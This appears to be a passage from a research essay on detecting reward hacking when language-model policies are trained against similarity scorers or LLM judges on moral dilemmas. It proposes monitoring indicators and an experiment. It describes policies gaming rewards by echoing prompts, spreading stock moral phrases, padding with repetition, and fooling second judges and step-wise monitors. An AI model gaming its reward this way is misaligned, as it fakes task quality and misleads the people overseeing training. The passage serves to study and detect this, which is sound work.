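A scorer that passes these tests can still fail on responses nobody thought to write, so a developer also needs to watch the training run. Every 20 or 25 steps, the developer can save the policy's responses to a fixed set of held-out dilemmas and measure the following.

The scorer grades each response twice, once as written and once with the prompt's words masked. Masking shifts the scores of good responses too, so a single measurement of the gap between the two scores means little. If the gap widens during training, that suggests the policy is getting more of its reward from the prompt's words.

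The training log should include coverage and density against the prompt, along with the number of output words that are not from the prompt. That number helps tell copying from the kind of shortening seen in the XSum runs.

**Phrase frequency across unrelated prompts.** For every sequence of four or five words that isn't in the prompt, a program can compute the share of dilemmas whose responses contain it. If "treat others with respect" rises from 3% of responses to 40%, the policy has probably found a stock phrase, which coverage would miss. A second check is to score each response against another dilemma's target text. This is adapted from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who rescored responses under the wrong prompts. The score should fall a lot if the response makes a specific argument, but very little if it relies on a stock phrase.

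Outputs can grow longer and more repetitive late in a training run, as happened with the critique-writing models of Wang, Wang and colleagues. Some scorers give repetitive text higher scores. When He, Zhang and colleagues added 30 copies of a summary's last four words to its end, one version of BARTScore rose from −2.98 to −2.35.

A second scorer that plays no part in training can help reveal reward hacking. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics with a cheap judge and graded it every 20 steps with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. If the stronger judge were only harsher by a fixed amount, its score would have kept rising with the cheap judge's.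 The fall therefore suggests reward hacking, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could also change as the policy changes.

The faults a second scorer can find depend on which scorer is used. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three strong judges that applied the same rubric as the training judge. With a weak training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But Gupta and Joshi report that judges given no rubric still preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubric itself was missing something.

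An entailment reward would likewise need two checks: a better entailment classifier to catch mistakes by the classifier used in the reward, and a scorer that measures whether the response is good advice.

**Blind human ratings.** The policy can also learn to fool the second scorer. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against reasoning judges and also fooled the supposedly more reliable judge. People should therefore rate a sample of responses from each checkpoint, mixed with responses from the starting model, without knowing which model produced each one. Raters may disagree with the decision in a response, so they should rate the reasons given for it separately.

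### Reading the indicators together

No single indicator except the human ratings says much about quality.

| Reward | What else changes | Human ratings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Overlap with the prompt rises | Rise | Possibly healthy: the policy uses more facts from the case |
| Rises | Overlap with the prompt rises | Flat or falling | The policy is echoing the prompt |
| Rises | A few phrases spread across prompts | Flat or falling | Stock moral phrasing |
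| Rises | Length or repetition rises | Flat or falling | Padding |
| Rises | Nothing else changes much | Flat or falling | A shortcut that these measures miss |

The first row describes the XSum run, in which coverage and people's ratings of factual support rose together, so stopping it because of the overlap would have been a mistake. If reward rises while ratings stay flat, that is a warning sign regardless of how the overlap changes, provided there are enough ratings to rule out chance.

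Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to date the start of the problem. They added a known bonus to a language-model judge's score:

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen feature, such as specific words, and 0 otherwise. The policy trained on $J_{\text{biased}}$, while the team recorded $J_{\text{clean}}$ separately. They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had passed set thresholds. A developer without a known bonus could instead use the gap between raw and masked reward and the share of echoes among the top-scoring responses.

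With $\alpha=0.5$, the bonus for specific words led to hacking by step 116 on instruction-following tasks and step 91 on health questions. Training on the clean score raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the word bonus raised it only to 44.4. A developer could easily mistake this smaller gain for a modest success. Hacking also began earlier when the rewarded feature had tended to accompany good responses in the first 60 steps. Developers can easily measure this association for echoes at the start of a run.

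Comparing checkpoints seems to matter more than reading single responses closely. Two automated monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of six runs, but an agent that compared early and late responses found it in all six.

### An experiment to settle the question

None of these studies tested whether a policy rewarded for similarity on moral dilemmas learns to echo them. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) has the closest recent design. It trained policies on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and added a reward for either the action or the reasoning, so that each could be studied alone. A language model graded the reasoning, and the paper acknowledges that nobody had validated its grades against human moral judgements.

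A direct test would start every run from the same instruction-tuned model and the same dilemmas, each with a human reference answer. Only the reward would differ:

- **Raw:** cosine similarity to the reference, from an embedding model fine-tuned on reference answers and good paraphrases.
- **Masked:** the same score after removing the prompt's content words from the response.
- **Debiased:** cosine similarity from an embedding model with the same fine-tuning, plus echoes as hard negatives and good answers that use the prompt's words.

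Fine-tuning the raw scorer as well keeps the effect of the extra training from being mistaken for an effect of debiasing. All three scorers should use plain cosine similarity. A separate comparison could later add the threshold used by Zhang and colleagues or the average-embedding correction used by Pappone and colleagues.

Each reward would need runs at several KL penalty strengths, from almost none to one that clearly slows the rise in reward, with at least five random seeds, matched across rewards. Three rewards, three strengths and five seeds make 45 runs. Five more runs should use the raw reward plus an explicit bonus for copying the prompt, following Wang, Hao and colleagues. If even those policies don't learn to echo, the training was too short or too weak to show anything about the other rewards. This could happen, since two of the eight settings in that team's main experiments never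 produced hacking.

The main outcomes would be the echo rate and blind human ratings of quality, both measured on held-out dilemmas at a training step chosen in advance. Raters should label a response as an echo if it adds no reason or decision to the prompt's content. A word-matching program would miss paraphrased echoes, which masking might encourage.

If echoes became more common and quality fell under the raw reward, while neither changed for the masked and debiased policies, then policies do find this shortcut and the remedies work. If echoes rose but quality didn't fall, the policy has probably learned to restate the dilemma before answering it, which wastes words but does little harm. If only the policies with the copying bonus echoed, the worry would seem exaggerated for that model and those settings, but five seeds would be too few to dismiss it. If 30% of runs under a given reward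 and KL strength learned to echo, there would be about a 17% chance that none of five runs did, and about a 3% chance that none of ten did.
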